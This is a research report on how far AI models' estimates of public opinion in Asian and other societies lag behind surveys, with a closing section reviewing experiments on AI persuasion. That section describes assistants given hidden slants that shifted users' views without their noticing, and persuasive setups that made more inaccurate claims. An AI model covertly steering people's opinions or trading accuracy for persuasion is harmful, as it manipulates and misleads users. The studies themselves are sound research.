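Suppose a question offers "agree", "neither" and "disagree". In the survey, 50, 30 and 20 percent choose these answers, while the model estimates 40, 30 and 30 percent. The cumulative share after the first answer is 50 percent in the survey and 40 in the model's estimate, and after the second it is 80 and 70. The two gaps of 10 points add up to 20, and dividing by two gives a distance of 10 points, or 0.10. If the model had estimated 40, 40 and 20 percent, the gaps would be 10 and 0 and the distance 0.05, because the misplaced people would be only one step from their real answer. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if its distance was at most 0.10.

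When the prompt named no year, the models' estimates were closest to the newest survey in 46 to 48 percent of cases and to the oldest in 37 to 38 percent, with the rest closest to a survey in between. More than half of the estimates were therefore closest to an older survey, but this measure has the same weakness as the implicit anchor. Saha and colleagues calculated what random choice would give for Llama. Where a question had only two surveys, the newest was closest 54.6 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Where it had three or more, the figures were 36.3 and 30.9 percent. Across all questions, the newest survey was closest about 46 percent of the time, against roughly 41 percent by chance.

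These answers therefore give very little indication of which year's opinions they reflect. One reason is that opinion hardly changed in a quarter of the comparisons, and when two surveys are nearly identical, which one is closer to the model's answer is mostly luck. The researchers had also dropped the quarter of cases where a model's undated answer was far from every survey, so the results describe the questions that the models know best.

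### Why another study found models up to date

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared models' answers with survey responses to 75 questions that appeared in Waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey, which ran between 2005 and 2022. Their alignment score is one minus the distance described above, averaged over the questions. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the score was highest for the newest wave. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because the people who rate answers during post-training live in the present and because the internet holds more text from recent years.

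Part of the disagreement comes from averaging across countries. Suppose a model's distance is 0.10 from the newest survey and 0.30 from an older one in one country, and 0.20 and 0.18 in each of two others. The newest survey has the smaller average distance, 0.17 compared with 0.22, but the older survey is closer in two of the three countries. Similarly, in the data from Daryani and colleagues, the newest wave has the smallest average distance for Claude but is the closest wave in only 36 percent of countries.

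The choice of countries also matters. Because the models fit most countries poorly, Liu and colleagues kept only those where a model scored within 0.02 of what the average of all countries' answers would score. They dropped three models that had fewer than five such countries. They made this selection using Wave 7 data, and a model that fits a country reasonably well in Wave 7 will tend to fit it less well in Waves 5 and 6, even if the model's answers don't reflect any particular year. The result is therefore weak evidence that models reflect recent opinion in general, and it doesn't cover the countries that were left out.

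The two studies also rank individual countries very differently. Liu and colleagues used 144 questions and prompts that named no country, and Thailand was among the countries their models matched best. When Daryani and colleagues used ten questions and named the country in the prompt, their models placed Thailand less accurately on the cultural map than any other country. A large error on that map therefore doesn't mean that a model misjudges Thai opinion in general.

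Yearly national surveys could date a model's information more precisely than survey waves taken five to ten years apart, but only where opinion moved in one direction. In Taiwan, support for same-sex marriage fell after 2012 and later recovered. A model's estimate of 61 percent would match the government's figures for 2021 and 2022, but an estimate of 54 percent would fit both the academic survey of 2012 and a point between the government's 2020 and 2021 surveys. The polls' different methods would add uncertainty, as they do for religion in South Korea.

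### Whether models show that opinion has changed

A model can be accurate about a society's present and still treat that society as if it had always been that way. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues asked the model about each country in each of its survey years, then compared the country's path across the map in the model's answers with its real path.

The models usually moved countries in roughly the right direction, within 90 degrees of the real movement in 83 to 92 percent of countries. That is a low bar, because a model that applied the common drift toward secular and self-expression values to every country would also meet it.

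In the ten countries where attitudes moved steadily in one direction, including Taiwan and Thailand, the models understated the change. Claude typically reproduced 45 percent of it, Gemini 56, GPT 58 and Qwen 68. In the four countries where attitudes barely moved, including the Philippines, every model showed more change than the surveys did. With only four countries, this could be chance, but it is consistent with the models applying a general trend.

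The team then tested whether the models' answers reflected the timing of each country's changes. It compared each step in a model's path with the real change from a different period, for example the model's change from 2005 to 2012 with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If the model's answers reflected the timing, the match should get worse. It did for Gemini and, marginally, for Claude, but not clearly for GPT or Qwen. The test is weak because most countries have only three waves and therefore two steps to swap. Among the 14 countries with four waves, GPT's answers also reflected the timing to some extent. Qwen's did not in any version.

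Models rarely reproduced a reversal in opinion. Six countries in the sample reversed direction during the period, including India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. The team counted a model as reproducing a reversal if it turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and covered at least half of the real distance. Four of the 24 combinations of model and country met both conditions: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Japan's change only just qualified as a reversal. India had one of the sharpest turns. Claude turned at the right time there but covered just under half the distance, while the other three models continued in roughly the same direction. No model reproduced South Korea's small turn.

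Saha and colleagues found the same weakness on single questions. When opinion had hardly changed, the models' estimates were accurate for both the older and the newer year in 54 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the model. When it had changed a lot (a distance of at least 0.20), they were accurate for both years in only 10 to 20 percent. In 80 to 87 percent of the comparisons with more than a slight change, both estimates were closer to the same year's survey, so the model in effect described the two years the same way. Some estimates for the two years were identical. Where they differed, the models typically showed only 26 to 40 percent of the largest changes.

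After these large changes, the models more often got only the newer year right than only the older year. For GPT-4o, this was 41 percent of cases against 26 percent. All six models showed the same pattern, though the difference was tiny for Llama. This is better evidence than the nearest-survey counts that models reflect recent opinion, because a large change makes the two surveys easy to tell apart.

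The models tracked changes in opinion less well in Asia than in the West. Where opinion changed a lot in the World Values Survey, they were accurate for both years in 35 percent of cases in Western countries, 21 percent in East Asia and 16 percent in South and Southeast Asia. They moved in the right direction in 75 percent of Western cases or slightly more, but in only 58 percent in South and Southeast Asia. The changes were about the same size, so size doesn't explain the gap. Where opinion was stable, the models did about as well outside the West as in it. The gap was also much smaller in data from the International Social Survey Programme, where accuracy was 30 percent in Western countries and between 23 and 29 percent in other regions. Part of the gap may therefore come from which countries and questions each survey includes.

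The models' accuracy also differed greatly by subject. On family questions in the International Social Survey Programme, their estimates moved in the right direction in 94 percent of cases after a large change in opinion. On democracy, social inequality and work, they did so only about half the time, about as often as guessing would. This is fairly good news for users who ask about marriage or women's employment. Religion is less predictable. Llama's estimates of how important religion is in people's lives moved in the opposite direction from the survey for India and exaggerated the change in South Korea.

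### What naming a year does

Putting the year in the prompt is the simplest remedy for outdated answers, but it achieves very little. In tests by Daryani and colleagues, adding the year of the latest survey changed the average placement error by less than 0.01 units for every model. GPT improved slightly, but the gain disappeared when the team allowed for the mix of countries. This part of the test is not very demanding, because models normally answer for roughly the present when the prompt gives no year.

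The older years are more informative. Saha and colleagues compared each estimate from a prompt that named a year with the estimate from the same prompt without one. Naming a year brought the model closer to the survey in 20 to 44 percent of cases and moved it farther away in a similar share. In many of the remaining cases, the two estimates were identical. When the prompt named the newer year, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer as it did without a year more than half the time.

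The exception was questions on which opinion had changed a great deal since the older year. Naming that year reduced the distance by 0.03 to 0.05 on average in all six models, a small effect compared with changes of 0.20 or more. Naming the newer year brought no clear benefit, whatever the size of the change. So a user who adds "in 2026" to a question about Korean opinion probably won't get a more current answer, though adding "in 1995" may produce a slightly more historical one.

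*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a study by researchers at Stanford University, offers a possible explanation. It compares the year a model gives when asked what year it is with the year implied by its choice between "was" and "is" in sentences about different years.

The researchers then told the models that it was a different year. One small open model, OLMo2-1B, had learned during post-training to use a year given in its instructions. Tested on 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, it stated the target year in 94.6 percent of cases. The year implied by its verb tense matched the target in only 1.7 percent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

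Larger models did better on some measures, but not consistently. Among nine models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (weights) did best. It stated the right year every time and used a tense that fit that year 53.3 percent of the time. A Qwen model with nine billion parameters also stated the right year every time but used a fitting tense only 1.1 percent of the time.

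Changing the training examples did not solve the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount. The stated year followed the shift almost exactly, but the implied year matched the target in only one of eight versions. Editing the model's weights directly could move either year, but no edit moved both. The stated year seems to be a superficial addition from post-training, while the association between years and tenses comes from the huge amount of text used in pre-training.

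Opinions may work in a similar way. Many assistants receive today's date in their instructions and can repeat it correctly, but the date may not change what they associate with Taiwan or Indonesia, which also comes mostly from pre-training. The parallel is only suggestive, because verb tense is a much simpler and more frequent pattern than public opinion in one country. Daryani and colleagues also caution that a model may contain information about past opinion that a simple prompt doesn't bring out.

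### Newer versions and models trained on dated text

If models lag because their training text is old, newer versions should lag less. The available comparisons show that newer versions are more accurate, but not whether they lag less. Liu and colleagues asked three generations of OpenAI models to answer as a person from China and scored the answers against China's Wave 7 results. With English prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.785, GPT-4 0.825 and GPT-5 0.895. With Chinese prompts, the scores were 0.809, 0.872 and 0.898. Prompting in Chinese raised GPT-4's score considerably but barely changed GPT-5's.

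Saha and colleagues tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.4, from 2026. When opinion was stable, GPT-4o was accurate for both years in 67 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 80 percent. After very large changes, the figures were 14 and 20 percent. GPT-5.4 was also much less likely to give identical estimates for two different years. But its undated answers were closest to the newest survey in 46 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o.

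Neither comparison could have shown that a newer model is more up to date. The surveys end in 2022 at the latest, and the training text for both GPT models that Saha and colleagues tested extends past that year, so GPT-5.4's later cutoff did not cover any additional survey years. The improvement probably comes from other changes between versions, such as more text, better post-training and larger models. The training text may also include published World Values Survey results, and a model could improve its score by memorizing them.

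A cleaner experiment would change only the training cutoff. Models trained from scratch on dated text make this possible. DatedGPT, which has yearly training sets, is one example, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes several others. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on past versions of Wikipedia and on news. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, which covers nearly the whole period of the surveys on the cultural map.

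A researcher could ask each yearly version the same question about Taiwan. If the 2012 version's estimates matched the 2006 survey and the 2018 version's matched the 2012 survey, the researcher would have directly measured a six-year lag. This method would avoid the main flaw of the implicit anchor, because a series of versions can show whether estimates change when the training text changes. The results would still apply mainly to small models, and English text about Taiwan may reflect changes in Taiwanese opinion later than Chinese text does.

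Kocur's own models show how strongly a model can reflect the period of its training text. They were trained only on Polish text published between 1800 and 1918, about 3.1 billion words, and the largest has 349 million parameters. Kocur found that words that entered Polish after 1918 were much less predictable for these models than words from the period, by about 3.1 bits per byte of text. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

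Keeping later text out was difficult because library catalogues gave wrong dates and the scanning software misread some years, turning 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia. After cleaning, up to 0.38 percent of the collection may still be later text from a library of transcribed literary works.

The models also make antisemitic statements and reproduce other prejudices of their sources, which clearly shows a model taking on the attitudes of the years its text comes from. But most of the documents are newspaper and magazine issues, so the models learned the views of people who wrote for the press, and there were no representative opinion polls in those years to show how far the public agreed with them.

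## An estimate of how quickly a model falls behind

Until someone tests a series of models that differ only in their training cutoff, researchers can only estimate how fast a model falls behind. A simple formula combines the survey trends with the tests of models:

gap = initial error + rate of change × years since the anchor date

The gap is the real share of people who hold a view minus the model's estimate of that share, so it is positive when the estimate is too low. The anchor date is the point in time that the model's answers best reflect, and the initial error is the gap at that date. The rate is the change in the real share in points per year, and it is negative when a view loses support. Suppose that at the anchor date a model's estimate of support for a policy was 40 percent and real support was 45 percent, and that support then grew by 2 points per year. Six years later, support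 is 57 percent, the model's estimate is still 40 percent, and the gap is 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 points.

The formula assumes that opinion changes at a constant rate and that the assistant answers without searching the web. The first assumption is weaker.

### How old a model's information is

The number of years since the anchor date is the sum of three consecutive periods: from the anchor date to the latest survey, from that survey to the training cutoff, and from the cutoff to the day someone uses the model.

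For the first period, the estimates by Daryani and colleagues average 5.6 years across their four models. That is an upper limit, and the true figure could be close to zero.

The second period is long in most of Asia. Most interviews for Wave 7 of the World Values Survey took place in 2018 in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea and Thailand, in 2019 in the Philippines and Taiwan, and in 2020 in Singapore and Vietnam. India's were in 2023. Two of the four models tested have published cutoffs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. If these models' information about Thai and Indian values ended with Wave 7, then at the cutoff it was more than seven years old for Thailand and about three years old for India.

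But models also learn from newspapers, national polls and ordinary writing online. Where that text reflects newer opinion, the second period shrinks, possibly to nothing. Existing tests can't show by how much, because they compare models with surveys that ended in 2023 or earlier.

Developers publish most of the dates needed for the third period. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9 for that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a June 2026 cutoff and a September 1 release for its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and endoflife.date, a community-kept list of software support dates, gives a release date of September 3. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's end of life on Amazon's Bedrock service as no sooner than September 8, 2027. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff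 but no retirement date. The retirement dates for Claude models are in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Training cutoff | Released | Earliest retirement | Months from cutoff to release | Months from cutoff to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | January 2026 (retired) | 7 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | June 2027 | 5 | 17 |
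| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 (Amazon Bedrock) | 5 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | Not given | 6 | – |

A current model's training text is therefore three to six months old on the day of release. If people use the model evenly over the following year, the text is on average a little under one year old when they use it.

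Many models stay in use for longer. Anthropic says it has historically announced the retirement of most models about a year after release. Judging by the dates in their names, the Claude models it has retired since 2025 lasted between 12 and 25 months. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available for more than three and a half years, from March 2023 to October 2026.

The time in use also depends on how people reach a model. GPT-4o left the ChatGPT app in February 2026, 21 months after its release, but OpenAI (2026) kept it in the API, through which companies build models into their own products, and plans to shut it down there in January 2027. So a customer-service chatbot could be relying on training text a year older than ChatGPT's. Some users also want to keep an old model. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers asked for more time. Models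 with public weights have no enforceable retirement date, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it.

### What retraining resets

A new release has newer information only if the developer also moves the cutoff. Google published model cards, short documents describing a model, for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash in September, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash have the same cutoff, March 2026. According to its card, 3.8 Flash's knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, 20 months before its release.

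Anthropic's cutoffs have moved forward five months at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have an August 2025 cutoff, while Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have a January 2026 cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models that were current in October. Someone who always used the newest Fable model would have had information almost eight months old at the end of August 2026 and about three months old the next day. The five-month difference corresponds to a change of one point on a question where opinion shifts by 2.4 points per year, and 0.4 points where it shifts by 0.9 points per year.

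Retraining is certain to shorten only the third period. If most of the new text about Thai values still refers to the 2018 survey, a later cutoff mostly adds more discussion of the same figures. South Korea's 2025 census results on religion came out after the cutoff of every model in the table, so a model that repeats the previous census figure gives a number that is nine points too high, whether its cutoff is in 2018 or June 2026.

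### Worked estimates

The estimates below use three ages and start from an initial error of zero, so they show the effect of aging alone.

- **Low, 1 year.** The model's answers reflect opinion at its training cutoff, and people use it about a year later.
- **Middle, 8 years.** The answers reflect the latest World Values Survey, about seven years before the cutoff, and people use the model a year after the cutoff.
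- **High, 14 years.** The answers reflect opinion about six years before that survey.

The rates come from the tables in earlier sections. The slow case is belief in Buddhas in Japan (0.1 points per year), the medium case is the share of South Koreans with a religion in the census (0.9), and the fast case is support for same-sex marriage in the Taiwanese government's survey since 2021 (2.4). The results were calculated for this report and do not come from a published study.

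| Attitude | Points per year | Low (1 year) | Middle (8 years) | High (14 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| Fast | 2.4 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 33.6 |

The gaps are in percentage points. For South Korean religion, the model's figure would be too high, because the real share is falling.

For most questions the true gap probably lies between the low and middle cases. The low case is more plausible where yearly polls get wide news coverage, as they do on same-sex marriage in Taiwan. The middle case fits questions that hardly anyone asks outside the big international surveys, such as whether children should learn obedience at home. The high case has the weakest evidence, since some or all of the six extra years may come from how Daryani and colleagues measured the lag.

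Past surveys can be used to check the straight-line assumption. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of South Koreans with a religion fell by 0.92 points per year. Extending that rate for another decade gives 34.7 percent in 2025, close to the census figure of 34.8. The same method would have failed badly ten years earlier, because the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2005. The forecast for 2015 would have been 55.5 percent, nearly 12 points too high.

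Taiwan fits the formula poorly. A model whose answers reflected the government's 2018 survey would have been 32.5 points too low in 2025, but the fast rate gives only 16.8. A model whose answers reflected the 2012 academic survey would have been 15.8 points too low, but the formula gives 31. The estimate is about half the actual gap in the first case and about twice the gap in the second, and the model with the older data would have been more accurate. The fast row is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

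### Aging compared with the initial error

Most models are wrong about a society's opinions before they age. Saha and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result, which is ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Aging would take 100 years to add that much error at the slow rate, 11 years at the medium rate and about four at the fast rate. So unless opinion moves as fast as it did in Taiwan, even a model counted as accurate may start with a larger error than aging adds while it is in use.

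The cultural map allows the same comparison for whole countries. Averaged over the four models, the placement error for Japan was 0.338 units, and Japan has moved along its path at 0.147 units per decade, so the error equals about 23 years of movement. For the Philippines, the error was 0.109 units and the speed 0.086 units per decade, or about 13 years. South Korea's error of 0.353 units equals about 20 years at the country's speed between 2001 and 2010.

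These figures differ greatly between models. Japan's error equals 17 years of movement for Gemini and 32 for Claude, while the Philippines' error equals 22 years for Gemini and 5 for Claude.

The calculation understates the size of the error for a country that reverses direction, because the speed counts all movement along the path, including movement that later cancels out. Japan's net movement was less than half the length of its path. At its net speed, Japan would take at least 46 years to cover 0.338 units.

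One more year in use adds at most 0.015 units to a model's error for Japan, or about 4 percent of the existing error. A newer training cutoff would therefore help little with questions about Japanese values in general, though it could still help with a single question on which attitudes are changing quickly.

Aging may matter more in Taiwan and Thailand, which moved steadily in one direction. Both moved faster than 0.13 units per decade, so their errors equal at most 24 and 31 years of movement, respectively. Some of the error may already come from aging, because Daryani and colleagues measured it against surveys from 2018 and 2019, when a model whose answers reflected an older survey would already have been behind. Aging can't be the main cause of the error in Japan, because the country moved too little. For Taiwan and Thailand, the published figures don't show how much of the error comes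 from aging.

### Why the direction of the error matters

Two models that start with errors of the same size can have very different errors a few years later. Suppose support for working mothers in some country is 50 percent and grows by 0.9 points per year. One model estimates it at 40 percent and another at 60. After eight years, support is 57.2 percent, so the first model is 17.2 points too low and the second is 2.8 points too high. The second model becomes more accurate for about eleven years, until opinion reaches its estimate, and then starts to fall behind.

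Something like this may be happening on the map's scale from survival to self-expression values. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries 0.04 to 0.12 units too far toward self-expression. A society moving that way at 0.15 units per decade would catch up with Claude's placement after about three years, GPT's after six and Qwen's after eight. If the survey was in 2019, the society would have passed Claude's estimate in about 2022 but would not reach Qwen's until about 2027. Until then, Qwen's estimate would keep getting closer to the truth, although it was the least accurate of the four at the start.

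On the other scale, most models err in the opposite direction. Claude, Gemini and GPT placed countries about 0.05 units too far toward traditional values, so a society that is becoming more secular moves away from their estimates from the start. GPT could therefore become more accurate about one part of a country's values and less accurate about another in the same year.

Models may also overstate how liberal people are on specific issues. On a ten-point scale of whether abortion is justifiable, the models' average estimate was 4.1 and the survey respondents' average was 3.2, although the two averages weight countries differently. Such an error would shrink over time where opinion is liberalizing and grow where it is becoming less liberal. In Hankook Research's polls, support for same-sex marriage in South Korea fell from 36 percent in 2021 to 32 percent in 2026. A model that estimated support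 at 41 percent would have been five points too high in 2021 and nine points too high in 2026.

It is unknown whether any one Asian society is currently moving toward or away from the models' estimates. For most countries, the paper by Daryani and colleagues gives only the size of the error. For the six countries that reversed, including India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, it also charts the models' scores against the survey scores, which shows the direction of the error. But opinion in those countries may have moved either way since their latest surveys, so Japan's error of 0.338 may have shrunk or grown.

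### What would overturn the estimate

The low case would be far too small if attitudes shifted suddenly. Support for same-sex marriage in Taiwan grew by 7.7 points per year between 2018 and 2021. At that rate, a model with perfect information at its cutoff would be 11 points behind after 17 months, the time from Claude Fable 5's cutoff to its earliest retirement. Switching to Fable 5.1 on the day it was released would have kept the gap to about five points, because Fable 5's information was then just under eight months old.

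If opinion reverses, a model's error may not grow with its age. A model that answered 54 percent, Taiwan's 2012 figure, would have been about 17 points too high in 2018 and nearly right again in 2020. Support has grown much more slowly since 2024, by 0.8 points between the last two government surveys, so the fast rate of 2.4 may already be out of date.

New survey data could change these rates. The provisional file from Wave 8 of the World Values Survey includes Japan, which at its past speed should have moved less than 0.1 units on the map since Wave 7. If it has moved 0.2, its speed has at least doubled, and the error of 0.338 equals at most 11 years of movement. The file also covers Bangladesh, where the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell by 1.4 points per year between 1996 and 2018. If that trend continued, the share would be about 29 percent in 2025. A result far from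 that would mean that even a 22-year trend poorly predicts the next seven years.

Testing models with successive cutoffs could narrow the range of ages, which causes most of the spread in the table. If the models' answers about Taiwan followed the yearly polls up to each cutoff, the middle and high cases would be wrong for questions with that kind of coverage. If the answers stayed near the 2019 survey even in models with later cutoffs, the low case would be wrong.

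## Experiments on whether AI models change people's opinions

One conversation with an AI model can change the opinions people report. In the largest experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people, and average opinion moved by about 2 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the topic. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the change remained a month later. Nearly all the participants were paid volunteers in the United States, Britain, Canada or Poland, and experiments in Asia are rare.

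In these studies, researchers randomly assign people to use a model or to join a comparison group. Any difference between the groups then comes from either the model or chance, and a large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. The drawback is that the setting is artificial.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it favor social media for one group and criticize it for the other.

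Afterwards, 35 percent of the people who had written unaided said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. The critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Few noticed the slant, and even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

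The team measured opinions only once, soon after the writing task, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. It also relied on people's recollection of their earlier opinions instead of measuring them before the experiment. Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, fixed the second problem in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments.

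In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant favored the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's views weeks beforehand, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who used the assistant again moved toward its position, while the comparison group's views did not change.

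Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Telling people about the slant, either beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. About three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Like the 2023 study, this one did not test whether the effect lasted.

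### Conversations with a model told to persuade

In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and two co-authors had about 2,200 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Three rounds of counter-evidence reduced belief in the theory by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate an issue with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, gender and politics, the odds that the opponent would agree more with its side afterwards were 81 percent higher than in a debate between two people. Without those details, GPT-4 did about as well as a person.

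The largest set of experiments followed soon after. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on an issue, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid.

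On average across everything the team tried, people who talked with a model ended 9.4 points closer to its side than the comparison group. Those who had disagreed with the model at the start moved 15.2 points. The team followed up a month later with people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested something harder to change, people's preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported one of the two candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, put the effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale. They compared it with political advertising, which by a realistic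 estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

The team found larger effects in the other places it studied. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved support by more than ten points, and AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports shifts of about ten points for the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The most likely reason is that Americans had little left to learn about Trump after hearing about him for a decade, while few people had a firm opinion on psychedelics.

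Some of these figures compare two groups that researchers pushed in opposite directions, so they overstate one model's effect on a person. In Canada, people who talked with the model backing Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked with the model backing his rival, Pierre Poilievre. But the pro-Carney model raised support for him by only 5.0 points compared with the same people's answers before the conversation.

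| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Immediate effect | Left after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, writing | 1,506 Americans | Writing unaided | 35 → 45% call social media good | Not measured |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues (from Dolan), writing | 2,582 people | Writing unaided | Nearly 0.5 on a five-point scale | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation | 76,977 Britons | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% (GPT-4o) |
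| Lin and colleagues, conversation | Over 2,300 Americans | Model backing the other candidate | 2–3 points | 25–34% |

The last figure in the table is the least certain. Lin's team measured how much each person's preference changed right after the conversation and found that 34 percent of that change remained more than a month later. If the 16 percent of participants who did not return had gone back to their old views, the figure would be 25 percent. The team also compared the two groups directly at the follow-up and found a difference of similar size, but the sample was too small to rule out zero difference.

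Researchers also disagree about whether conversation adds anything to a written message. Hackenburg's team found that talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more than reading a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring made messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two American trials, with 811 and 838 people, in which a chatbot did about as well as paid humans and fixed texts, and its effects lasted a month. Trials of that size can easily miss a three-point difference, so Hackenburg's British result is the better guide.

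### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg's team gave the models eight sets of instructions. The simplest told a model to be as persuasive as it could, and it shifted opinions by 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, the largest shift of the eight. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simplest instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that human campaigners use in long, personal conversations.

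Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the differences in persuasion between the conditions the team tested. Personal information added 0.4 points on average and never more than one, far less than Salvi's result suggests. Salvi's experiment had about 1 percent as many participants and compared the model with human opponents, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

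Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart and thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent the reply with the highest score. This raised a small open model from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o, and someone without a large budget could do the same.

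Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

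Inaccuracy was probably a side effect and not the reason the models persuaded people. Telling one model to make up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. The Canadian experiment also suggests this. When Lin's team told the models to avoid facts, the gain in support for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5, and the accuracy of the models' messages fell by about five points on a 100-point scale. Models seem to become less accurate when they have to produce many claims quickly or argue without factual claims.

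This matters for models with old information because the facts they can supply in large numbers are mostly older ones. A model could argue persuasively about Taiwanese marriage law using a dozen real but old figures from 2018.

### Slant that nobody intended

Most people use an assistant for tasks such as summaries or help with an essay, and any slant in its answers is a by-product of training rather than the result of instructions to persuade them. The writing experiments resemble ordinary use in that participants did not know the assistant favored one side, but the researchers had deliberately made the slant strong. In the 2023 study, 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. Commercial assistants may well be less consistent, so these experiments show how much a slanted assistant could change people's opinions, not how much current ones do.

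A study by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and others in *PNAS Nexus* comes closer to ordinary use. People read a chatbot's accurate summaries of historical events. Nobody had asked the chatbot to persuade, but the framing still influenced readers' opinions. Karell called the effects "modest" but thought they could compound for frequent users, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*.

Another American team gave people chatbots with a hidden political bias and found that a few exchanges were enough to change their opinions. The team measured only the immediate effect, as PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* notes. *IssueBench* (2025) measures political bias in the text models write by combining 3,916 kinds of writing request from real conversations with 212 political issues. It does not test whether that text changes readers' opinions.

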